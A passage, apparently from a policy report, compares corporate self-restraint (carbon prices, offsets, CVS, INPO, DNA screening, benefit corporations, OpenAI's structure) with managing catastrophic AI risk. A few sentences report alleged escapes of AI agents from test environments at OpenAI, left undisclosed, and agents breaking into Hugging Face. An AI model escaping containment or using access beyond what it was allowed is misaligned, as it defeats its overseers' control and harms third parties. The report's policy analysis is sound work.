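| Median internal price in a global stock index (FCLTGlobal) | 49 |
| Social cost, US government estimate, 2021 | 51 |
| European Union permit price, 2025 | about 75 |
| Microsoft's fee on business travel | 100 |
| Social cost, academic estimate, 2022 | 185 |
| Social cost, US Environmental Protection Agency estimate, 2023 | 390 |

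The typical company that prices carbon therefore charges less than even the lowest of these estimates of the harm. Trellis reported that the companies with the highest fees tend to earn large profits per ton emitted, which suggests that they charge what they can afford. Swiss Re, an insurer, charges $134 on its own emissions and business travel. Microsoft's $100 fee also covers only part of its emissions, about 1%.

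Some internal prices also reflect what a company expects a government to charge it, rather than the harm to outsiders, so using them is ordinary financial planning. *Integrating Climate Into Corporate Finance* (Lyu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from carmakers in 2021. Volkswagen used a price of about $500 a ton, but only for new cars sold in Europe, where it faced fines for exceeding emission limits. Ford used the European permit price, then about $32, and traded permits among its European factories.

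More broadly, companies tend to adopt internal carbon prices when they face or expect regulation. In a study of large listed companies in 2022, Dao found that those subject to outside regulation were more likely to adopt an internal price. Lyu and colleagues found that US companies became less likely to use one after the United States announced in 2017 that it would withdraw from the Paris climate agreement. If companies had adopted these prices only out of concern for other people, a change in expected regulation should have made little difference.

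### What happened to adopters' emissions

The study by Lyu and colleagues covers 2,024 listed companies in 54 markets from 2014 to 2021. Of these companies, 697 had adopted an internal carbon price. Their emissions grew more slowly over the two years after adoption but did not fall overall. Companies with higher internal prices emitted less per dollar of revenue the next year, though their total emissions were higher.

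Adopting an internal carbon price slightly reduced operating profit margins, by about 0.4% over the next one to two years. Companies in the United States also shifted investment from their more profitable divisions to less profitable ones. This shift supports the view that the prices were more than publicity, since a purely symbolic policy should not have changed where companies invested. Lyu and colleagues found no significant effect on shareholders' returns after adjusting for risk. An earlier study of a narrower group of companies found higher profits among adopters.

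Companies choose whether to adopt a carbon price, which makes its effect hard to isolate. A company that has already decided to close its coal plants might also adopt a price, but its emissions would have slowed anyway. Selection can also make prices look less effective, because heavy emitters are more likely to adopt one and may find it harder to cut emissions. This probably helps explain why higher prices were associated with higher total emissions.

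Lyu and colleagues partly address the problem by comparing adopters only with other companies that report their emissions to CDP. This makes them less likely to mistake the habits of companies that volunteer climate data for the effect of a carbon price. But each company still chose whether to adopt a carbon price. The study therefore offers weaker evidence of cause and effect than a trial that assigns the price at random, although its sample is far larger than Yale's 20 buildings.

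### Offsets that bought less than they promised

Companies can also pay others to cut emissions. A carbon offset, or credit, certifies that a project elsewhere has prevented or removed one ton of emissions. Its benefit to the climate depends on what would have happened without the payment. If a landowner was never going to cut down a forest, paying to protect it prevents no emissions.

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke, Kontoleon and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 carbon crediting projects with 51 studies of similar projects that had issued no credits, according to the Max Planck Society's *Climate Impact of Carbon Crediting Projects Is Substantially Overestimated*. The credited projects had issued credits for almost 1 billion tons, about a fifth of all credits issued to that date. Less than 16% of these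 credits represented real reductions.

| Type of project | Share of credits that were real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Cleaner cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction |
| Better forest management | No statistically significant reduction |

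If 16% of credited reductions were real, a company that paid $10 for a one-ton credit would be paying $62.50 for each ton it prevented. If it counted each credit as a full ton, it would also think it had canceled out emissions that were still doing harm.

West and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about forests in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (2023), which compared 26 conservation projects in six countries with similar unprotected areas. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than claimed.

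The seller of a credit gains by exaggerating how high emissions would have been without the project, and the buyer has little reason to object because it wants cheap credits. The people harmed by climate change take no part in the sale.

Paying to remove carbon dioxide from the air can avoid some of these problems, since it is easier to check how much a machine has captured than how many trees a landowner would have felled. But voluntary demand for removal comes largely from one company, so a change in that company's plans could remove most of the market. By April 2026, Microsoft accounted for more than three-quarters of disclosed removal purchases, according to Facilities Dive. That month, news reports said it was pausing new purchases. Microsoft replied that its program "has not ended" (Bloomberg Government, *Microsoft Rejects Speculation It's Axing Its Carbon Business*, 2026), and it announced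 another purchase soon afterward.

### Why catastrophic risk is harder to charge for

Carbon suits an internal fee because a company can measure its emissions. Microsoft can estimate its own from fuel bills, electricity meters and suppliers' records, and the estimates of carbon's social cost in the table differ by a factor of less than eight. An AI developer cannot measure catastrophic risk directly, and the yearly probabilities in the earlier examples, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, differ by a factor of 100.

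Carbon also does its damage gradually. A company that sets its fee too low can see its emissions rise and increase the fee the next year, and the mistake will have added little to the total harm. A developer that charges itself too little for catastrophic risk might see no sign of the mistake for years and be unable to correct it after a disaster.

Weil's objection to taxing AI models by size also applies inside a company. If a developer charged its research teams for each hour of computing, they would run fewer experiments but have no reason to make each one safer.

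A developer could tie a fee more closely to the harm by charging teams for recorded safety failures, such as an agent escaping a test environment. California alleges more than 80 such escapes at OpenAI, so they may be common enough to price. But the fee would give teams a reason not to look for escapes or report them, which could hide the warnings the company most needs. An electricity meter records a division's consumption whether or not its manager wants it to. A developer would need similar monitoring that its research teams could not switch off.

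A developer could also try to offset its risk by paying for protection against disasters, such as faster vaccine production. This might do a lot of good, but the offset would be even harder to verify than a forest credit. The developer would have to estimate how much its spending reduced the expected harm from a pandemic that might never happen, and judge whether a government would have paid for the same protection anyway.

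## Companies and industries that restricted their own sales or practices

Some companies have stopped selling a harmful product altogether, and some industries have agreed on rules for their own conduct. These cases resemble an AI developer turning customers away or holding a model back more closely than carbon fees do. In several of them, competitors could take the business a careful company gave up.

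### CVS and the smokers who shopped elsewhere

In September 2014, the US pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,800 stores, giving up about $2 billion in sales a year, according to Fortune (2015). Smokers could still buy cigarettes at gas stations, supermarkets and other pharmacies.

In *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017) measured how many of 8,952 American households that had bought cigarettes that summer stopped. They counted a household as having stopped if it then went six months without buying any.

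| Where the household had bought cigarettes | Households | Average packs bought in three months | Stopped within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at CVS | 185 | 13 | 31% |
| At CVS and elsewhere | 453 | 41 | 11% |
| Only elsewhere | 8,314 | 30 | 19% |

The households that bought cigarettes only at CVS were lighter smokers, which probably made it easier for them to stop. After adjusting for this and other differences, such as income, Polinski and colleagues estimated that these households were 38% more likely to stop buying cigarettes than those that bought only elsewhere. At that rate, of every 100 CVS-only households, about 24 would have stopped anyway, and 31 did. Of the 76 that would have kept buying, 69 found another shop, so leakage was about 90%. Given the margin of error on the 38% estimate, leakage could range from 85% to 98%.

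Households that had bought cigarettes both at CVS and elsewhere were no more likely to stop buying them than households that had never bought them at CVS. The households that used both had bought about three-quarters of the CVS cigarettes in the sample, so leakage across all of CVS's sales could have been even higher, unless these smokers cut down without stopping.

State sales figures suggest a larger effect. Polinski and colleagues compared 13 states where CVS had a large market share with three where it had no stores. They estimated that smokers in the 13 states bought 95 million fewer packs over eight months, a fall of 1%. If a pack cost about $6, CVS had been selling at most 220 million packs nationwide every eight months, so more than 40% of its lost sales would not have moved to other stores. That is hard to believe given the household records. The estimate's margin of error runs from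 39 million to 152 million packs, and the lower end would fit those records much better.

CVS paid for the study and employed all its authors, but an outside commentator in Contemporary Pediatrics' *Consumers buy fewer cigarettes after CVS stops selling them* described the reduction as small. CVS's earnings still rose the following year because its business managing prescription drug benefits made up for the lost sales, according to AJMC, a journal on managed care. The company was also presenting itself as a health care provider, and selling cigarettes did not suit that image.

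### Dick's Sporting Goods

In February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Dick's Sporting Goods, then one of the four biggest gun sellers in the United States, discovered that it had sold the attacker a shotgun, which he did not use in the shooting. The company stopped selling assault-style rifles and stopped selling guns of any kind to customers under 21.

Dick's estimated that its gun restrictions cost it about $150 million in sales, or 1.7% of annual revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Restricting Gun Sales Cost Dick's $150 Million Last Year* (2019). Its chief executive, Ed Stack, later gave a figure of $250 million, as reported in Fox Business' *Former Dick's Sporting Goods CEO defends stance on gun restrictions despite backlash*. Fortune (2019) put the loss at about $300 million and attributed it to customers leaving for Cabela's, Bass Pro and local dealers.

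Leakage can't be calculated from these figures. They include boots and jackets that gun buyers would have bought on the same trip, and Dick's accounts don't distinguish customers who bought a rifle elsewhere from those who didn't buy one at all. Most of the demand probably moved to other shops nearby, since they were selling similar guns.

Dick's destroyed about $5 million worth of rifles instead of returning them to the manufacturers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). This kept other shops from selling those rifles, though the manufacturers could make more.

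The chain had stopped selling assault-style weapons once before, after the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, but that policy did not last, according to Fox Business' *Dick's CEO*. A company acting alone can drop a restriction whenever it likes.

CVS and Dick's both stopped selling products they could do without. A frontier developer is in a similar position when it refuses requests for help with biological weapons, since those requests bring in almost no money. Withholding its best model is much harder, because it may depend on that model for most of its revenue.

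### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989, the industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to join. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution and emergency planning.

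The codes set no limits on emissions. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in theory expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but a decade later it had never done so, partly because antitrust law restricts how far competitors can punish one another.

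King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the program with public records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared plants of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that joined were dirtier than average for their size and branch, and they then improved more slowly than companies outside the program. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. Few companies joined or left in those years, so that test could easily have missed an effect.

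The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report a large improvement even if the program had no effect.

Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, which raises the same problem as in the studies of carbon prices. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by using conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Their earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, but should not directly change how much a Dow plant in Louisiana pollutes. If Louisiana plants owned by such companies become dirtier or cleaner, the program is the likely reason. This reasoning fails if a plant under pressure develops cleaner methods that the company's other plants then copy.

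Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants they studied was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of decline. King and Lenox suggest this happens because a shared badge makes careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders, which reduces the pressure on members to improve.

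The same two economists found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). Membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A different statistical method put the figure at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which was still worth $180 million a year in avoided losses.

One possible explanation is that a company suffers much of the harm from an explosion, which wrecks its own plant and injures its own workers, so it has good reason to take its peers' advice on preventing one. Extra emissions harm the company much less and are easier for the public to overlook. If this explanation is right, a voluntary code is most useful where companies have a selfish reason to follow it but don't know how to prevent the harm, and it does little about harm that falls on other people.

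From 2005, the program required members to have outside auditors certify them. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found that this had no significant effect on accidents, and *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no significant effect on emissions. This suggests that companies grading themselves was not the only problem. Audits may achieve little unless failing one has consequences for the company.

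The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, is more positive. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 of their facilities undergo outside audits. It does not compare members with companies outside the program.

### INPO and the nuclear industry

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran US nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another, though no law required it. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, told Camacho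 that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

Around 2010, a team of about 20 people, many of them experienced staff on loan from other companies' plants, inspected each site every two years. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president read out every grade at a private meeting of all the companies' chief executives, and an executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

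INPO was voluntary, but the Price-Anderson Act had already given its members a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all other US reactors must contribute, up to a limit. The commentator Devanney argues that this made the owners one another's insurers, and that they set up INPO once Three Mile Island had made them realize it. Friedman's plan for shared liability among AI developers is much like this arrangement.

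Insurance also gave INPO power over individual companies. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, charged less for plants with better INPO grades. It also expected its customers to belong to INPO, and Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

INPO could also turn to the regulator. In the mid-1980s, its inspectors found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. According to a presentation published by the Washington think tank CSIS, INPO needed that victory because some members had challenged its authority during its first five years.

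The utilities did not lose customers over strict inspections because most were local monopolies at the time, and a household in Philadelphia could not switch to a company with laxer safety standards. The inspections also saved money by reducing shutdowns. Research at MIT in 1998 found that INPO's work had led to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power, and INPO told Camacho that restarting a reactor after even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

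The nuclear industry's safety record since Three Mile Island has been good, but it is still hard to tell how much of that is due to INPO. All the utilities joined at about the same time, so there is no group of non-members for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident.

It is not yet clear whether the arrangement can survive competition from new companies. Of the nine companies in a US government program for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, Camacho reported. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year, while Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers question any expense that does not directly add to their profits. The NRC also plans to inspect plants less often, partly because Nieh considers the industry's own safety culture strong. Fewer inspections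 could weaken INPO, which has relied on the NRC to act when a company ignores INPO's warnings.

### DNA suppliers that check their customers

Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialist companies. Some sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus, so many suppliers voluntarily check both the sequence and the customer. This screening is the closest precedent for gated access to AI models, because suppliers serve nearly everyone and try to turn away the few dangerous buyers.

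The Center for Health Security (2026) at Johns Hopkins University said in February that many leading US suppliers already followed the standards in a proposed federal law. But coverage is far from complete. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030.

Sellers that don't join a restriction matter more here than they did for cigarettes. When CVS stopped selling tobacco, a few smokers seem to have quit instead of buying elsewhere. A person planning an attack is much more determined, so a careful supplier's refusals achieve little while others sell without checking.

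Screening also puts a supplier at a disadvantage. Suppose a company fills 100,000 orders a year and makes $20 on each, and screening costs $3 per order. Screening would reduce its annual profit from $2 million to $1.7 million. The company might also lose impatient customers to competitors that ask fewer questions.

A large buyer can reverse this incentive. On November 5, 2026, the US government announced that researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers that screen, under rules that take effect in stages over 340 days (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). If 40% of the company's orders came from such researchers, it would now earn $1.2 million without screening and $1.7 million with it. Screening could still reduce earnings for a supplier with few customers in American universities.

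The policy leaves out buyers without federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close that gap. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require all gene synthesis providers to screen, with audits and penalties of up to $750,000 for companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

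Many suppliers want such a law, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry support among the reasons for its political momentum. Companies that already screen have reason to support a law because it would impose the same cost on their competitors. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures, and Hopkins thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers.

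### When the restrictions held

| | Could rivals take the sales? | Could others see a breach? | Did one company's accident hurt all? | Did the state stand behind the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVS | Yes | Yes, any shopper could | No | No |
| Dick's | Yes | Yes, any shopper could | No | No |
| Responsible Care | Partly | Poorly, as members graded themselves until 2005 | Yes | Only through the threat of new laws |
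| INPO | Hardly | Yes, inspectors and other chief executives could | Yes | Yes |
| DNA screening | Yes | Not easily | Probably | Partly, from late 2026 |

INPO is the only case with all four conditions in its favor, and it has the strongest record. Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since INPO differs from Responsible Care in several ways. Fear of a shared bad reputation was not enough, because chemical companies had that fear after Bhopal and Responsible Care members still did not cut pollution faster than nonmembers. Visibility was not enough either, because everyone could see that CVS had kept its word, and most of its customers who smoked still bought their cigarettes elsewhere.

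AI developers resemble the DNA suppliers more than the nuclear utilities. Their customers can switch easily, and outsiders can see a model's price and release date but not how the company tests it or uses it internally. California alleges that OpenAI did not disclose most of its agents' escapes. One developer's accident has also not clearly hurt the others so far. Anthropic went public at a record valuation only months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

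A worse accident might change that, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. INPO, Responsible Care and the restrictions at Dick's all followed disasters. If AI developers also waited for a disaster, and it were large enough, they might have no chance to change their practices afterward. The DNA suppliers are a more encouraging example, since many began screening before anyone had used their products to cause a catastrophe.

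## Studies of public benefit corporations and mission drift

Dick's restricted its gun sales because its executives chose to, and it had already dropped one such restriction. A company can try to make its good intentions last by becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware PBCs. PBC status lets directors spend money on reducing catastrophic risk but does little to make them do so, and researchers have rarely measured whether they do.

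### What the law asks of directors

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions allow that benefit to be a reduction in negative effects on people other than stockholders, so an AI developer could name the prevention of catastrophes. A PBC's directors must balance the named benefit, the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects.

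The law doesn't say how much weight to give each of these. Directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest satisfy the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" their decision. A PBC's directors could therefore lawfully pay for the earlier safeguard, which cost a $1 trillion company $300 million a year and saved the company itself only $100 million. They could also lawfully refuse, since a sensible person might doubt the risk estimate.

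The main argument for the public benefit corporation (PBC) is that its directors are free to spend money on a public benefit at stockholders' expense. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who did the same might have to defend the decision in court. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, notes that legal scholars disagree about how strictly ordinary directors must serve stockholders, but agree that they have wide latitude. They can usually say that a costly choice will pay off in the long run. CVS, for example, stopped selling tobacco without being a PBC. The PBC form therefore matters most when directors can't plausibly claim that stockholders will benefit, as when they spend money to prevent harm greater than the company could ever pay for.

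A recent ruling supports this argument. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, needed money and made a deal that gave two of its largest lenders control of the company. Some stockholders sued, alleging that the committee that evaluated the deal had breached its duties. On July 29, 2026, a Delaware court dismissed the case because the stockholders had not overcome the legal protection for PBC directors, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026). No court had directly addressed the PBC form before, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*.

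The court also held that Revlon duties do not apply to PBCs, as reported in Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). These duties normally require directors selling control of a company to seek the best price for stockholders. A PBC's directors could therefore prefer a buyer with stricter safety practices to one offering more money. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) cautions that they should still keep a clear record showing that they considered the relevant interests.

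### Who can enforce the purpose

People outside the company cannot sue over how directors strike the balance, because directors owe them no legal duty. In one of Dammann's examples, a PBC's charter names the economic development of a particular city as its purpose. If the company ignores that purpose, the city cannot sue. Likewise, people endangered by a reckless AI developer could not use PBC law to demand a safeguard. They could sue for damages after an accident, as they could with any company.

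Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. Stockholders of a private company worth $1 trillion would need $20 billion of shares to sue, so going public makes a lawsuit much easier to start. It would still be hard to win because directors have so much freedom. Dammann adds that neglecting the public benefit often costs stockholders nothing, so directors may not have to fear paying damages.

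Delaware also requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has served its purpose. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and it need not publish the report or hire an outside auditor unless the company's own rules require it. Companies may also ignore reporting requirements. *The Future or Fancy* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) cites an earlier study which found that only 8% of a sample of benefit corporations, a similar form in other states, had produced a report.

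To give up public benefit status, a corporation needs a board resolution and the votes of a simple majority of shares, down from two-thirds before 2020. Because stockholders elect the board, Dammann doubts that the need for a resolution would hold back a determined majority for long.

### Charters that could have promised more

A company can write stronger commitments into its charter than the law requires. Dammann read the charters of all 19 PBCs that had traded on a stock market by the end of 2023, leaving out shell companies set up to buy other businesses. He also compared 17 of them with 340 ordinary corporations of similar size that had been listed for the same length of time.

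| Commitment | Listed PBCs that had it |
|---|---|
| More than a simple majority needed to drop PBC status or change the purpose | 4 of 19 |
| Some shares with extra votes, which founders often hold | 9 of 19 |
| At least one of these two | 11 of 19 |
| Help for stockholders who sue to enforce the purpose | 0 of 19 |
| Certification by B Lab, directly or through a subsidiary | 12 of the 17 still listed |

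Of the 15 companies that let a simple majority drop the purpose, 13 required a larger majority to change other parts of their charters. The weaker protection for the purpose may reflect inexperienced lawyers more than bad faith. A company was about 9 percentage points more likely to have at least one of the first two protections for each earlier PBC listing its law firm had worked on. But with only 19 companies, the pattern could easily have another explanation.

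Shares with extra votes protect the purpose only while the people who hold them still believe in it. Certification by B Lab, a nonprofit that rates companies' social and environmental performance, is based on past conduct and doesn't bind a company in the future. PBC boards had about as much protection from stockholders as other boards, averaging 5.06 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 5.00 at ordinary corporations.

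Dammann argues that it is too early to tighten the law, because listed PBCs are new and still experimenting. A firm commitment to a public benefit can also make it harder to raise money if investors lose interest in the cause. This would be a serious problem for an AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for its next model.

### Why investors put money into PBCs

Dorff and colleagues found that many investors funded public benefit corporations (PBCs), even though a PBC can put other people's interests ahead of its investors'. Between 2013 and 2019, 295 Delaware PBCs raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds, and most of the largest investors were conventional, profit-seeking firms. However, the average round was $7.2 million, compared with $16.5 million for other companies that the same investors funded. The gap was widest among more mature start-ups, where the median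 round was $5 million for PBCs and $21 million for the others.

Later data are more favorable to PBCs. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, matched records of all Delaware PBCs up to 2024 with venture capital deals. Within three years of their founding, 11.2% of PBCs had raised venture capital, twice the 5.6% rate for ordinary start-ups. Excluding companies that converted to the form later and comparing start-ups founded in the same year narrowed the gap to 2.9 percentage points. Controls for industry and location barely changed it. The average PBC deal was also slightly larger, at $20.3 million against $18.8 million.

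Among 372 companies that both converted to public benefit corporations and raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted in the same quarter as their first such investment or later, when investors could often have blocked the change. This is evidence against the idea that investors dislike the form but accept it to get into promising companies, because most of the companies should then have converted before venture capitalists invested.

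Chen and Mezzanotti attribute much of the funding advantage to investors who care about more than money. After a venture capital firm raised a fund with social goals, it became 13 percentage points more likely to invest in a PBC in a given year. More than 20 states have restricted how far public pension funds, which supply much of the money for venture capital, may consider goals other than financial return. After a state did so, PBCs' share of venture deals there fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a typical level of 1.2%. The quality of the PBCs that received funding, as measured by their patents, did not change significantly.

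This funding is good evidence that PBCs can attract money, but investors' interest in social goals can fade. New PBC registrations in Delaware fell from about 700 in 2020 to about 400 in 2023. The funding also doesn't show that PBCs give up profit to protect anyone. A PBC that behaved exactly like an ordinary company would have no trouble attracting conventional investors, and Dorff and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish a real purpose from a marketing label.

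### The missing measure: harm avoided at a cost

Other studies measure whether companies with a social purpose survive and make money. Staples and Sharma (2026), in *Social Mission and Startup Survival*, followed California companies founded in 2012 and 2013. By 2025, 18.2% of the 99 benefit corporations were still active, compared with 24.6% of the 138 ordinary corporations. The difference is not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a serious disadvantage for benefit corporations. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 17 percentage points in favor of ordinary corporations to 4 points in favor of benefit corporations.

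Arikan and Tosun (2023) studied British companies with B Lab's certification between 2006 and 2019. Private certified companies became less profitable relative to similar uncertified ones, while certified public and charitable companies did better than their peers. Lower profits might mean that the private companies paid to protect others, or that certification was expensive and distracted managers.

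A direct test would look for decisions in which a company gave up profit to reduce harm, and would compare PBCs with similar ordinary companies. Such evidence is scarce. Koehn (2017) noted in *How beneficial are benefit corporations* that few studies had examined the social performance of benefit corporations. Dammann's comparison of environmental and social ratings comes closer to a direct test than the studies of funding do. On a scale from 0 to 1, PBCs averaged 0.30 and ordinary corporations 0.34, a difference that was not statistically significant. But only nine PBCs had ratings, those ratings came from their first year as listed PBCs, and many scholars doubt that such ratings measure much.

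*Stakeholder Orientation, Environmental Performance and Financial Benefits* studies a related legal change, using data on companies in Canada and the United States from 2002 to 2020. Laws in some US states let the directors of any corporation consider people other than stockholders. Companies in those states and in Canada had better environmental performance than companies in other states. This suggests that giving directors more freedom might reduce harm, though the places also differ in other ways. In the United States, better environmental performance also raised profits, so those companies may not have sacrificed anything. Preventing an AI catastrophe could require a developer to give up a great deal of revenue, and a company that helps others when doing so is profitable might still refuse.

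### How a mission drifts

Mission drift occurs when commercial aims gradually displace an organization's stated purpose. It can begin when a company takes on new investors who did not choose it for its purpose. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, was certified by B Lab when it went public in 2015. Investors soon complained about slow growth and high spending. Dammann recounts that in 2017 Etsy fired Chad Dickerson, its chief executive of six years, eliminated the team that monitored its social and environmental work, and let the certification lapse.

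Etsy was not a PBC, but PBC status would not have protected Dickerson's job. A PBC's stockholders elect the board as they do at an ordinary company, and the board appoints the chief executive. Investors could have replaced the managers without changing the stated purpose.

However, new investors do not necessarily oppose a social purpose. Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, and United Therapeutics, a drug maker, were the first two major listed companies to become PBCs, according to Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised them. They converted after Delaware reduced the required vote to a simple majority. Their stockholders had bought shares in ordinary corporations and then agreed to the broader duty. The lower threshold helped Veeva convert, but it would also make it easier for Veeva to become an ordinary corporation again.

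A takeover could make a PBC abandon a costly purpose faster than pressure from existing stockholders would. Dammann points out that a buyer could acquire a PBC, stop the spending that reduces its profits, and resell it for more. If investors value a company at 20 times its yearly profit, dropping the $300 million safeguard would add $6 billion to the value of the $1 trillion company, or 0.6%, which is too little to justify a takeover. If the company gave up $15 billion a year by holding back its best models, reversing that policy would add $300 billion, or 30%. Few buyers could afford a company that large, but its existing stockholders could make the same calculation and vote for a new board.

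Paying managers in shares also gives them an incentive to protect the share price. An executive with $50 million in shares would lose $5 million if delaying a model lowered the share price by 10%. Shares also give executives a reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the company, but no reason to count harm that exceeds the company's value. Delaware law does not treat share ownership alone as a conflict of interest in these decisions, so a director who stood to lose $5 million could still count as disinterested.

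The choice of managers can slow mission drift or speed it up. Chen and Mezzanotti cite theoretical work by Bettignies, Liu and Robinson in which investors who cannot easily monitor a company's social goals back founders who sincerely hold them. This may work well while the founders are in charge, but later stockholders may want different qualities in a successor, particularly if the company is falling behind competitors.

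A vague purpose makes mission drift hard to recognize. If an AI developer defined its public benefit as making AI go well for humanity, its directors could cite that purpose to justify either withholding a dangerous model or releasing it to keep a less careful rival from taking the lead. A promise to keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below a stated limit would be harder to reinterpret, although the developer would still estimate that chance itself.

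## How AI companies wrote and rewrote their own missions

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their purposes vaguely. OpenAI's is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Neither purpose includes a limit on risk. The rules on who controls each company, who profits from it and who can stop a release are more specific, so changes in them are easier to trace.

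### OpenAI's three structures

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose founders wanted it to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no investors, and its board chose its own successors. Supporters pledged $1 billion but gave only about $130 million, so OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*).

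OpenAI created a capped-profit company in 2019. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything beyond the cap would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, whose board controlled the company and could in principle stop any release.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left the board.

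By late 2024 OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control. McDonnell and Rozenshtein predicted that public benefit corporation status would then be a "fig leaf". In April 2025, AI researchers and prominent figures in law and finance, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had a say because they supervise charities, to block the plan, according to Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026). In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed a different restructuring in October 2025.

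The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the new structure on several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the new PBC and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk limits.
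- The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board, and within a year the Foundation needed at least one other director who did not sit on it either.

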